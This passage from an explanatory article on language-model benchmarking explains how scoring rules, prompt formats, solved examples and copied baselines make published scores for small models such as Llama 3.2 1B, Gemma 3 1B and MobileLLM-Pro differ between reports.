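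- no: ln 0.54 ÷ 3 = −0.616 ÷ 3 = −0.205

The model considers "no" more likely, but per-character scoring records its answer as "yes", just because the word is longer.

This effect is small when the two probabilities add up to one, since "yes" still needs at least 45% to win. But they often add up to less. A base model that hasn't picked up the format may give most of the probability after "Answer:" to full sentences and little to either word. If "no" gets 6%, "yes" wins with anything above 2.4%. Per-character scoring therefore favours "yes", most strongly for the models that are worst at the format.

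Since most of BoolQ's right answers are "yes", this push can raise a weak model's score. Gu and colleagues' results are consistent with that. These are the BoolQ scores of three older open models of about one billion parameters:

| Model | Raw | Per character | PMI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 1B | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 51.3 | 56.0 | 42.3 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 63.6 | 65.8 | 53.6 |

Among the larger models, the per-character rule sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Gu and colleagues call the gain an accidental side effect and recommend raw scores for BoolQ. They also considered PMI, which would cancel out a model's general preference for "yes" or "no", but argued that a model should be able to produce such common words without that correction.

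The BoolQ row in Meta's table is labelled acc_char, so the scoring rule may partly explain why Llama 3.2 1B's 62.51 is so close to the score from always answering "yes". Gu and colleagues measured 69.4 for the same model using raw scores and five solved examples. The examples could account for the whole difference, so one would need to score the same run under both rules to see whether the rule contributed.

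### Which rule suits which benchmark

Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on ten tasks to choose a rule for each task in their standard. They used five hand-picked examples per prompt. Two of the tasks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, are not in Meta's table. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with five options per question. The table below shows the average cloze score of the 15 models under each rule. The last column counts the models for which that rule gave the highest score.

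| Task | Raw | Per token | Per character | PMI | Most frequent winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | PMI (10 of 15) |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 | Per character (13) |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 | Raw and per character (7 each) |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | PMI (8) |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | Per character (15) |
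| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 | PMI (8) |
| OBQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 | PMI (15) |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | Per token and per character (7 each) |
| SIQA | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | Per character (13) |

WinoGrande is missing because the choice of length rule doesn't affect its scores. One of its items reads, "John moved the couch from the garage to the backyard to create space ..." The harness fills the blank with "garage" in one prompt and "backyard" in the other, then compares the probability of "is small" after each. The ending has the same length in both cases, so every length rule picks the same answer.

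The choice of rule matters most on HellaSwag and OBQA, where the averages under the best and worst rules differ by 17 and 21 points, respectively. Pythia 1B scores 20.2% on OBQA under the raw rule, which is worse than guessing, and 40.4% under PMI. The rule can also change which of two models scores higher. On OBQA, TinyLlama leads OLMo 1B by 1.8 points under the per-character rule but trails it by 2.6 under PMI. These gaps amount to only 9 and 13 of the test's 500 questions.

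Gu and colleagues recommend PMI for ARC-Challenge, OBQA and CommonsenseQA, because answers in these sets often contain unexpected words. Their example is "whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "bathtub" even when the longer term fits the question. For most other tasks they recommend the per-character rule. They also chose it for MMLU, where PMI performed best slightly more often but takes more computation. On average, the recommended rule came within about one point of the best rule for each model, so picking a rule separately for every model gains little.

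The rule that gives the highest scores may not be the best measure, however. The endings-only test showed that HellaSwag's endings contain many clues of their own. PMI subtracts how probable an ending is without its context, so it probably removes much of the credit for those clues, while the per-character rule keeps it. The per-character rule's 13-point advantage over PMI on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence that it measures common sense better.

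Meta's table uses the per-character rule for ARC-Challenge and OBQA, where PMI usually gives higher scores. For the three small models above, PMI would add 3 to 4 points on ARC-Challenge and 10 to 15 on OBQA. Models within Meta's table can still be compared if every entry in the row follows the same rule. But comparing scores from different rules can rank models in the wrong order. OLMo 1B is weaker than MobileLLM-Pro by most measures, yet it gets 47.6 on OBQA under PMI, higher than MobileLLM-Pro's 43.60 in Meta's table.

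### The same question with letters

In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt contains the question about Earth's core, then the lines "A. iron", "B. rock with some water" and "C. rock with some ice", and finally "Answer:". The harness runs the model once and looks up the probabilities of A, B and C as the next token. Suppose a small model gives them 0.31, 0.36 and 0.29. The harness records B, which is wrong, although the same model gave "iron" the highest score under the raw cloze rule. These near-equal probabilities suggest that the model has learned that a letter should come next but not which one.

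The answer letters all have the same length, so no normalisation rule is needed. Spacing still matters, because many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. The "A" in the list and the "A" after "Answer:" could then be unrelated tokens to the model. Gu and colleagues avoid this by putting a space before each letter in the list.

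The harness can also score a model without using the answer it would have written. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote", which isn't one of the options. A harness that compares only the probabilities of the four option letters still marks the model correct if the right letter is the most probable of the four, while a harness that has the model generate its answer marks "Zygote" wrong. Solved examples in the prompt make such answers less common.

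Gu and colleagues tested all 15 models in both formulations. These are some of their results on ARC-Challenge, where random guessing gets about 25%:

| Model | Letters | Cloze (PMI) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia 1B | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 1B | 25.3 | 38.6 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 26.4 | 38.1 |
| StableLM2 1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 27.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 69.0 |

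The eight models that Gu and colleagues describe as the weakest scored between 24% and 28% when answering with letters, close to chance, and between 31% and 50% in cloze form. Only the cloze scores are useful for comparing these eight models' knowledge of science. StableLM2 1.6B is not among the eight when models are ranked by their average over both formulations. It scores well with letters, even though three of the eight rank above it when each model is judged by its better formulation.

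Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can answer with letters, since StableLM2 can and Falcon, which has over four times as many parameters, can't. Training makes a large difference. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo 7B 0424 on MMLU throughout its training. Its letter scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose above its cloze scores, which levelled off. Some newer small models have also learned the format. Qwen2 0.5B gets 48.4% on ARC-Challenge with letters. In Chen and colleagues' re-test on MMLU, Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 48.2%, while the larger Gemma 3 1B scored 26.2%.

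The cloze formulation understates how many questions strong models can answer correctly. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on ARC-Challenge in cloze form on Hugging Face's leaderboard, but 78.6% with lettered options in Meta's model card. Both tests used 25 examples, so the label "25-shot ARC-Challenge" fits both. Llama 3 70B gets 31% of the questions wrong in cloze form and 6% with lettered options.

This ceiling probably has two causes. First, a model may spread its probability over many wordings of the correct answer, such as "mostly iron" or "iron and nickel", while the harness scores only the exact text of the option. Second, some questions require comparing the options. One ARC question asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands, and the options are dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion. If the prompt lists all four, the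 model only has to pick the one with the most friction. Without the list, "the palms" or "the fingertips" would be a reasonable answer.

HellaSwag and WinoGrande are exceptions. Even Llama 3 70B scores slightly higher on HellaSwag in cloze form (89.5%) than with lettered options (89.1%), and its cloze score on WinoGrande is 4.5 points higher. The task in both tests is already to choose the natural continuation of a text, so adding letters only makes it less direct.

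### Taking the better of the two scores

Gu and colleagues' standard calls for running every model in both formulations and reporting the higher score. Nearly all the small models would tie at 25% on ARC-Challenge if only the letter formulation were used, and the strong models would bunch together well below their real ability if only cloze were used. Taking the higher score lets developers follow one model from early training to the end and compare a 1-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter model on the same scale.

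Under this standard, two scores in the same column may come from different tests. Qwen2 0.5B leads Llama 3.2 1B on ARC-Challenge by 48.4 to 43.5, but the Qwen score comes from the letter format and the Llama score from the cloze format. Qwen may know more science, or it may only have learned to answer with letters, which lets it benefit from seeing the options. Gu and colleagues mark every letter score with a dagger so that readers of their table can see the difference, but the dagger is lost when someone copies only the number into another table.

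All ten of Llama 3.2 1B's scores come from the cloze format, while six of Qwen2 1.5B's come from answer letters. The gap between their averages, 58.0 and 70.5, therefore reflects differences in both knowledge and format. A model that becomes able to answer with letters can also gain many points at once without having learned many new facts.

When two scores are close, reporting the higher one also adds a little luck to the result. Pythia 1B gets 56.8% on BoolQ with letters and 56.6% in cloze form, and the standard reports the first, although the difference is only two questions in a thousand. The choice hardly matters here because both scores are below the 62% that a model would get by always answering "yes". Printing both scores for every model would be a simple improvement, since the evaluator has already computed them and readers could then compare models in the same format.

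### TriviaQA and exact match

On TriviaQA, the model has to write an answer, and the harness checks whether it is correct. For example, the question "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" might have the accepted answers "dry ice" and "solid carbon dioxide". A typical harness goes through five stages.

**Generation.** The prompt contains a few solved questions, the new question, and then "Answer:". Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so that repeating the run should produce the same text. A base model might continue with "Dry ice." and then write and answer another trivia question on the next line.

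A base model may keep generating text after its answer, so the harness needs a rule for where to cut it. A common choice is the first line break, which leaves "Dry ice." in this case. If the rule cuts too late, the next question becomes part of the answer. A harness that also stopped at every full stop would cut too early, shortening a correct answer like "St. Louis" to "St".

The harness cleans up the text by removing differences that shouldn't count, such as capital letters, punctuation and spaces at the ends, so "Dry ice." becomes "dry ice". In lm-eval, the person who sets up a task chooses which of these to ignore and can add their own patterns to ignore.

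The harness compares the cleaned text with every accepted answer. When a task provides a list of these answers, lm-eval counts the output as correct if it matches any of them.

**Scoring.** The answer gets 1 if it equals an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

This is how several answers to the example would fare if the harness stops at line breaks, ignores capitals and deletes punctuation:

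| Text the model writes before the line break | After clean-up | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Dry ice. | dry ice | 1 |
| Solid carbon dioxide | solid carbon dioxide | 1 |
| Dry ice, because it doesn't melt | dry ice because it doesnt melt | 0 |
| It is called dry ice | it is called dry ice | 0 |
| Dry-ice | dryice | 0 |
| Liquid nitrogen | liquid nitrogen | 0 |

Only the last answer is factually wrong, but three correct ones also score zero. Two fail because they contain extra words, and the third fails because the clean-up deleted its hyphen without leaving a space. A harness that replaced hyphens with spaces would mark it correct.

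A scorer could instead give credit whenever an accepted answer appears anywhere in the text. This would accept correct answers that contain extra words, but it would also accept hedged answers such as "dry ice or liquid nitrogen" and wrong ones such as "not dry ice". lm-eval can apply both strict and flexible scoring to the same output. It has no default metric for generated answers, so the author of each task has to choose.

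Exact match tests both whether a model has learned a fact and whether it can give a short answer in the expected form. A 0-shot prompt has no examples to show a base model that the answer should be a few words followed by a line break. A score of 24% could therefore come from a model that has learned 24% of the answers, or from one that has learned 40% but often keeps generating text after the answer.

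Llama 3.2 1B has scores close to both of these figures. Huber and colleagues list it at 23.81 on TriviaQA, and Chen and colleagues, who used five examples, measured 40.7. Both groups tested the same pre-trained model, so the 17-point difference must come from how they ran the test.

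## Why one model gets different scores in different reports

Llama 3.2 1B didn't change between the two TriviaQA tests. Its download page, Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, describes it as a static model released on 25 September 2024. The scores therefore differ because of the harness or its settings.

### What a harness fixes besides the scoring rule

A harness has to turn each question into text, and the format varies. One prompt introduces the question with "Question:" and another with "Q:", and an option label may be "A." or "(A)". Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the formatting and the solved examples made as much as an 80% difference to accuracy on a single task. That is an extreme case, and scores stayed stable when Gu and colleagues made small changes to the wording of their own prompts or swapped the examples. They expect larger effects from unnatural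 prompts, such as ones with rare symbols as option labels.

Chen and colleagues tested a bigger change of format, though only on instruction-tuned models. They ran the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, once with the benchmark's official software and no chat template, and once with lm-eval and a chat template. The template wraps the prompt in the markers that surrounded conversations in the model's training data. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering in both runs.

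| Tuned model | Official software, no template | lm-eval, chat template |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| MobileLLM-Pro | 10.9 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 38.8 | 48.9 |

MobileLLM-Pro scores lowest of the three 1B models in the first column and highest in the second. Gemma's score of zero almost certainly means that the scorer failed to extract its answers, since even random guesses would sometimes be right.

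The number of solved examples also varies. For HellaSwag, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used ten and HELM, a test suite from Stanford, used none. A comparison of published ARC-Challenge scores by Gu and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect. Four models have both a 0-shot score from Meta's Llama 2 paper and a 25-shot score from the leaderboard, all in cloze form with per-character scoring:

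| Model | 0-shot | 25-shot | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MPT 7B | 42.6 | 47.7 | 5.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 42.4 | 47.9 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 | 59.4 | 10.0 |

The two sources used different software, so the examples may not account for the whole gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few examples. Gu and colleagues chose five because earlier analyses had found little change beyond that. They also picked the examples by hand, because a random draw can include a badly written question, or four questions with the answer A and one with the answer B.

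The harness also determines which questions are used. Gu and colleagues use the test split if its answers are public and the validation split otherwise. They draw their samples of 1,000 questions with a fixed random seed, so everyone who follows their standard gets the same questions. They don't report how much a different split or sample would change the scores.

Many models were trained with a special start-of-text token at the beginning of every document. Gu and colleagues advise adding it to the prompt for models that need it, and name Gemma as one. Chen and colleagues used it in their tests. Leaving it out gives such a model a kind of input it was never trained on, which could lower its scores considerably, but neither group compared scores with and without the token.

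Compressing a model to 8 or 4 bits per parameter can change its scores a great deal. Huber and colleagues found that rounding MobileLLM-Pro straight to 4 bits lowered its benchmark average by 17 points. When they trained the model to tolerate the rounding, the average fell by only 0.4 points. Anyone who tests a compressed copy should therefore report its score separately. Gu and colleagues recommend using each model's default precision and advise against 8-bit loading unless it gives identical results.

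Scores can differ slightly even at the same precision, because the type of graphics card and the batch size (the number of questions processed together) slightly affect the rounding of intermediate results. This can change which of two nearly tied answers the model chooses, even with greedy decoding. Chen and colleagues let the software pick the batch size, so a rerun on other hardware could change a few answers.

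Software versions can also affect scores. Meta's *MobileMoE-M-Base*, the download page for one of Chen and colleagues' models, lists the package versions that Meta checked. It also tells users not to switch on a tokenizer fix that one version of the Transformers library recommends in a warning, because the model's default tokenization is already correct. Switching it on could split the same prompts into different tokens. The page gives no figure for the effect on scores, but a change to lm-eval in 2023 shows how large a version effect can be.

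### LLaMA on MMLU in 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's first LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, investigated by testing several models with three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators, HELM, and the version of lm-eval that the leaderboard used.

All three programs showed five solved examples and listed the options with letters. Their prompts differed only slightly. The original opened with a line naming the subject of the questions, HELM added an extra space and the word "Question:", and lm-eval dropped the subject line and put "Choices:" before the options. The programs also differed in how they decided which answer the model had given:

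- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM took the model's most probable output and counted it only if it was the right letter.
- lm-eval compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the option text.

These are some of the scores, converted to percentages:

| Model | Original | HELM | lm-eval, old version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
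| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B scores about 7 points higher than Falcon 40B under the first two programs but 4 points lower under the third. The old lm-eval method lowered the strong models' scores and raised Falcon 7B's score from near chance to 35%.

How the answer is read probably affects the score more here than the wording of the prompt. The original code and HELM used nearly the same prompt and scored only the answer letters, and their scores differed by at most 2.4 points for each of the eight models Hugging Face tested. But lm-eval used both a different prompt and a different scoring method, so Hugging Face's comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

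Volunteers then rewrote the MMLU test in lm-eval to match the original code, and Hugging Face began re-running the whole leaderboard. LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores from lm-eval before and after the update should differ by about 15 points, even though the model, benchmark and harness name are the same.

### Llama 2 13B on ARC-Challenge

In 2024, Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores from papers, a model card and the leaderboard, and found a similar spread. The table gives the scores for two of Meta's models alongside Gu and colleagues' own results.

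| Where the score appeared | Examples | Form | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Probably cloze | 48.8 | — |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | 49.4 | — |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Cloze | 49.4 | — |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| OLMES | 5 | Letters | 67.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Letters | 67.6 | 78.6 |

Llama 2 13B scores about 10 points higher on the leaderboard than in the 0-shot rows, and another 8 points higher in the rows where the prompt lists lettered options. The last two rows differ by no more than a point for both models, although one setup used five examples and the other 25. This fits the view that examples beyond the fifth add little.

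These two models score almost the same on the leaderboard, but the newer one is 11 points ahead in the Llama 3 card.

### MobileLLM-Pro and its rivals, tested again

Meta's MobileMoE paper of May 2026 makes it possible to do the same for the table that Meta published in November 2025. Chen and colleagues needed baselines for a new family of models, so they ran MobileLLM-Pro, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and others through lm-eval under identical settings. Ten of their benchmarks also appear in the older table. Here are both sets of scores:

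| Benchmark | MobileLLM-Pro, 2025 | 2026 | Gemma 3 1B, 2025 | 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag | 67.11 | 66.2 | 62.30 | 62.2 | 65.69 | 64.2 |
| BoolQ | 76.24 | 77.5 | 63.20 | 66.6 | 62.51 | 63.6 |
| PIQA | 76.55 | 76.6 | 73.80 | 74.9 | 75.14 | 75.1 |
| SIQA | 50.87 | 48.4 | 48.90 | 42.9 | 45.60 | 42.8 |
| TriviaQA | 39.85 | 43.2 | 39.80 | 35.7 | 23.81 | 40.7 |
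| Natural Questions | 15.76 | 15.6 | 9.48 | 10.7 | 5.48 | 12.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.62 | 52.5 | 38.40 | 39.3 | 38.28 | 40.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.28 | 76.6 | 73.00 | 72.2 | 63.47 | 61.8 |
| WinoGrande | 62.83 | 63.2 | 58.20 | 58.8 | 61.09 | 61.3 |
| OBQA | 43.60 | 43.2 | — | 36.8 | 37.20 | 36.6 |

MobileLLM-Pro still leads both Gemma and Llama on all ten benchmarks. On the nine benchmarks where all three models have scores in both years, its average lead over Gemma grows from 5.7 points to 6.3, while its lead over Llama shrinks from 8.6 to 6.4. The claim that it beats both models on these tests is therefore well supported.

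The ranking of Gemma and Llama is much less stable. In the 2025 table, Gemma scores higher on six of the nine shared rows and by 2.9 points on average. In the re-test, it scores higher on only three rows, and the averages are 0.2 points apart. Gemma's 16-point lead on TriviaQA becomes a 5-point lead for Llama.

On TriviaQA, though, the older table was less favorable to Meta's new model, which led Gemma by 0.05 points there and by 7.5 in the re-test.

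About half of the 29 scores reported in both years changed by less than one point. Scores on PIQA, WinoGrande and OBQA changed least, and the largest change among them was Gemma's 1.1-point gain on PIQA. The largest changes overall were on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SIQA.

### What could have caused the shifts

Explaining why a model's score shifts between reports requires the settings of both tests. Chen and colleagues give most of theirs in an appendix, including the exact name of each model file and lm-eval task, but not the version of lm-eval. Huber and colleagues have no evaluation appendix and state little about their settings beyond the labels acc_char and em.

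| Setting | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Not stated | lm-eval, with vLLM to run the models |
| Examples for TriviaQA and Natural Questions | Not stated | 5 |
| Examples for ARC-Challenge | Not stated | 25 |
| Examples for the other seven | Not stated | 0 |
| Scoring of HellaSwag, PIQA, both ARC sets and OBQA | Per character | Length-normalised (acc_norm) |
| Scoring of SIQA, BoolQ and WinoGrande | Per character | Raw |
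| Start-of-text token | Not stated | On |

SIQA is the only benchmark where the settings suggest a likely cause. All three models score lower in 2026, by 2.5, 6.0 and 2.8 points, and the scoring label changed from per-character to raw. When Gu and colleagues tested 15 models, SIQA scores averaged about 6 points lower with raw scoring than with per-character scoring. The change in scoring would lower the scores and could plausibly account for the size of the drops, although other unstated settings may have contributed.

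The scoring rule changed in the same way for BoolQ, but BoolQ scores went up. The per-character rule's bias towards "yes" now looks like a weaker explanation for Llama's low 2025 score, because Llama reaches only 63.6 with raw scoring and no examples. Gu and colleagues measured 69.4 with raw scoring and five examples, so the examples probably matter more for Llama than the scoring rule does.

Llama's 17-point gain on TriviaQA is harder to explain. It also gained 6.5 points on Natural Questions, the other benchmark where the model has to write its answer, but hardly moved on PIQA, WinoGrande or OBQA. A general fault, such as a missing start-of-text token, would probably have lowered its 2025 scores on those three benchmarks too, so the cause is more likely specific to written answers. The 2025 prompts may have had no examples, or the harness may have cut off the answers at a different point,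 cleaned them up differently or used another set of questions. The 2025 report doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

If Meta tested MobileLLM-Pro the same way in 2025, that setup must have lowered its scores much less than Llama's, since it gained only about 3 points on TriviaQA in the re-test and nothing on Natural Questions. Huber and colleagues' ablations suggest a possible reason. Near the end of pre-training, they made four copies of the model, trained each on 60 million tokens from a different domain, and then averaged the copies into one model. Two of the four copies gained over 3 points on TriviaQA, about 4 on Natural Questions and 5 to 7 on BoolQ. Sixty million tokens is tiny compared with the 1.4 trillion in the main phase, so those copies may have learned more about how to answer questions than about the facts themselves.

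That would make the 2025 table a poor measure of Llama's factual knowledge. When both models get five examples and the same documented setup, MobileLLM-Pro's lead over Llama falls from 16.0 points to 2.5 on TriviaQA and from 10.3 to 3.6 on Natural Questions, both tests of factual recall.

Gemma's shifts don't fit this pattern. Its score fell 4.1 points on TriviaQA and rose 1.2 on Natural Questions, and the five examples alone can't easily explain both changes. Its missing scores are marked "Not published", which suggests that its 2025 column came from Google's own results. If so, Google's settings also affect the comparison. The cause of the TriviaQA drop is unknown.

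Both papers also tested a 4-bit version of MobileLLM-Pro that Meta made for phone accelerators, which helps show whether such shifts are systematic. Between the papers, its SIQA score fell by 2.7 points and its TriviaQA score rose by 3.5, compared with a fall of 2.5 and a rise of 3.4 for the uncompressed model. The two versions have different parameters, but their scores moved in the same directions by nearly the same amounts, which suggests that the shifts came from the test setup rather than from stray rounding errors. The OBQA results weaken this evidence, because the compressed model gained 2.4 points while the uncompressed model lost 0.4.

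It probably isn't worth looking for a cause behind every shift of a point or less, because scores vary by that much even within the 2025 report. Its main table gives MobileLLM-Pro 52.62 on ARC-Challenge, while an ablation table gives 54.16 for the averaged model that Huber and colleagues say they released as the base version. Scores on nine of the ten benchmarks are slightly higher in the ablation table, and the PIQA score is identical. Huber and colleagues may have tested a slightly different average of the four copies, but they don't mention doing so.

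The comparison between MobileLLM-Pro and Llama also varies much more between reports for the instruction-tuned versions. On HellaSwag, tuned MobileLLM-Pro beats tuned Llama by 58.4 to 41.2 in Huber and colleagues' table but loses by 52.2 to 61.7 in Chen and colleagues' test.

### Four ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 3.2 1B

Meta had already published benchmark scores for Llama 3.2 1B when it released the model, and NVIDIA, which also distributes it, reprints the table. With Gu and colleagues' result, that makes four different ARC-Challenge scores for the same base model:

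| Where the score appeared | Examples | Label or rule | Score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Meta's Llama 3.2 model card | 25 | acc_char | 32.8 |
| MobileLLM-Pro report | Not stated | acc_char | 38.28 |
| MobileMoE re-test | 25 | acc_norm | 40.3 |
| OLMES | 5 | Cloze, PMI | 43.5 |

Three of the four scores come from Meta. The card and the MobileMoE re-test both used 25 examples and labels that normally mean the same thing, but their scores are 7.5 points apart. Their scores are closer on some other benchmarks. On MMLU with five examples, Llama scores 32.2 on the card and 31.4 in the re-test. On DROP, a reading test, with three examples, NVIDIA's reprint of the card gives 28.0 and Chen and colleagues report 27.9.

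The larger models' scores on the card help explain the ARC-Challenge gap. Llama 3.1 8B is listed at 79.7, which matches the score of its close relative Llama 3 8B with answer letters and is far above that model's cloze scores. Meta therefore almost certainly used answer letters for the card. The 1B model may be one of those that can't yet answer reliably with a letter, which would explain why it scores only 8 points above chance.

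The label acc_char isn't a reliable sign of a cloze test, because Meta's card uses it for scores that evidently came from answer letters. The ARC-Challenge scores in the MobileLLM-Pro table probably did come from a cloze test, since all three are within about 2 points of those in the re-test.

### Attempts at a common standard

Gu and colleagues proposed OLMES to end this guesswork. It specifies the prompts, the five examples, the questions and the scoring rule for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They published the prompts and code, along with the reason for each choice. Earlier projects such as HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard had also tested many models in one consistent way, but Gu and colleagues argue that those projects didn't always explain their choices and that most developers didn't adopt their methods.

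OLMES doesn't cover tasks where the model writes its answer, and Gu and colleagues left those for future work. OLMES therefore excludes TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where Llama's scores changed most between Meta's two papers.

A shared harness also helps, but only if people record exactly what they ran. lm-eval numbers the versions of its tasks so that a score can be traced to a particular form of the test. This would have distinguished the two kinds of MMLU score in 2023. The Open-1B developers went further by using one frozen copy of the harness for every model, which also kept the rest of the software from changing between runs.

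Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026) builds on OLMES for developers who need to test a model repeatedly while they are building it. It separates the benchmark from the way the model runs, so developers can change one without rewriting the other. A task name can include its settings, so "arc_challenge:mc:3shot" means ARC-Challenge in multiple-choice form with three examples. The software saves each run's configuration with its results, gives each score a standard error, and can compare two checkpoints question by question. Ai2 designed the tool mainly for work inside a laboratory, but these records would also help outside readers if developers published them.

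Scores still differ between laboratories partly because each laboratory has its own evaluation software. Meta produced the scores on the Llama 3.2 card with an internal evaluation library, which outsiders can't rerun. A laboratory that switched to a public standard couldn't compare its new scores with its older ones unless it re-tested the older models. Scores can differ even when some of the same people are involved, as with the MobileLLM-Pro and MobileMoE papers, which share four authors.

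Researchers also disagree about whether it is fairer to give every model the same prompt or to give each model the prompt that suits it best. OLMES partly takes the second approach by reporting the better of the cloze and letter scores. Chen and colleagues treated all the tuned models the same way on MMLU-Pro. They left out the chat template because most of the models scored better without it, although this lowered Qwen3.5 2B's score by ten points.

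Two setups can give the same model different scores even when both are documented well enough to repeat. Chen and colleagues used lm-eval with no examples for BoolQ, while OLMES prescribes five, so Llama 3.2 1B has published scores of both 63.6 and 69.4. Either score can serve as a baseline for another model tested in the same way, but a new model's score of 66 would be above one and below the other.

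## Baseline scores that are copied or missing

A new model's developers may test a rival model themselves or copy its score from the rival's own report. If they do neither, the cell for that score in the results table stays empty.

A re-run score allows the most direct comparison, because the developers can test both models with the same questions, prompts and scoring rule. The gap then shows how the models compare under that setup, which may still suit one of them better. A copied score comes from the rival's own developer, so the gap between it and a new score reflects differences in the tests as well as in the models. Readers can't separate the two unless they know the settings used for both scores. If a score is missing, readers can't compare the models on that benchmark.

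Meta's MobileLLM-Pro table almost certainly contains all three kinds of entry, but Huber and colleagues mark only the empty cells.

### Where the Gemma column comes from

The appendix of *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists scores for Google's base models, and its column for the 1B model contains every Gemma score in Meta's table. The appendix also gives the number of solved examples in each prompt. The last column of the table below shows the number Chen and colleagues used when they re-tested Gemma in 2026.

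| Benchmark | Google's score | Meta's entry | Examples, Google | Examples, 2026 re-test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag | 62.3 | 62.30 | 10 | 0 |
| BoolQ | 63.2 | 63.20 | 0 | 0 |
| PIQA | 73.8 | 73.80 | 0 | 0 |
| SIQA | 48.9 | 48.90 | 0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 39.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Natural Questions | 9.48 | 9.48 | 5 | 5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.4 | 38.40 | 25 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.0 | 73.00 | 0 | 0 |
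| WinoGrande | 58.2 | 58.20 | 5 | 0 |

All nine scores in Meta's Gemma column match Google's digit for digit. Google rounded eight of them to one decimal place and gave Natural Questions to two, and in Meta's table the same eight end in a zero. A fresh test would be very unlikely to reproduce that pattern. When Chen and colleagues reran the model, none of the nine scores matched Google's. The column's two dashes also fall on the only two benchmarks for which Google gave no score for this model. Huber and colleagues don't name the column's source, but the scores were almost certainly copied from Google's.

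Meta's label acc_char fits Google's method on the seven multiple-choice rows, since Google also normalised by length in characters. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Google calls its metric "accuracy", while Meta's label is exact match. Huber and colleagues don't report how many solved examples they put before each question, so a reader can't tell whether MobileLLM-Pro was given ten on HellaSwag, as Gemma was. If it was given none, its 4.8-point lead over Gemma on that benchmark may be understated.

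Google's settings also help explain why some of Gemma's scores changed in the re-test. The number of examples differs only on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where Gemma's scores moved by 0.1 and 0.6 points. The larger changes came on benchmarks where both tests used the same number of examples. On SIQA, neither test used any, so the change from per-character to raw scoring is an even more likely cause of the 6-point drop. The scoring rule also changed on BoolQ, where the per-character rule's bias towards "yes" may have helped keep Gemma's copied score close to the majority-class score.

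Gemma's 4-point drop on TriviaQA is unexplained. Both tests used five examples, so the difference may come from the wording of the prompt, the choice of questions or the way the harness matched answers. MobileLLM-Pro's 0.05-point lead on this benchmark comes from comparing tests run by two laboratories, so it isn't good evidence that the model is ahead or tied.

Copying doesn't seem to have hurt Gemma overall. Its copied scores average 51.9 over the nine rows, and its re-test scores average 51.5.

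The Llama column is harder to trace. Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 1B, as NVIDIA reprints it, has base-model scores for only two of the eleven benchmarks. The needle-in-a-haystack score is 96.8 in both the card and the column, but the ARC-Challenge scores differ by more than 5 points, so Huber and colleagues didn't copy both scores from the card. They probably ran most of the Llama evaluations themselves, and they may have copied the needle score or reproduced it with the same internal software.

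### The two empty cells

Huber and colleagues claim to beat both baselines on "each individual metric", but Gemma has no score for OBQA or the needle test, so the claim rests on eleven comparisons with Llama and nine with Gemma.

On OBQA, MobileLLM-Pro answered 218 of the 500 questions correctly, or 43.6%. Gemma would have needed 219 to score higher. That is high for a small model but possible. SmolLM2 1.7B, a somewhat larger model from Hugging Face, got exactly 219 in Chen and colleagues' tests. When the MobileLLM-Pro report came out, readers could not rule out that Gemma was ahead on this benchmark.

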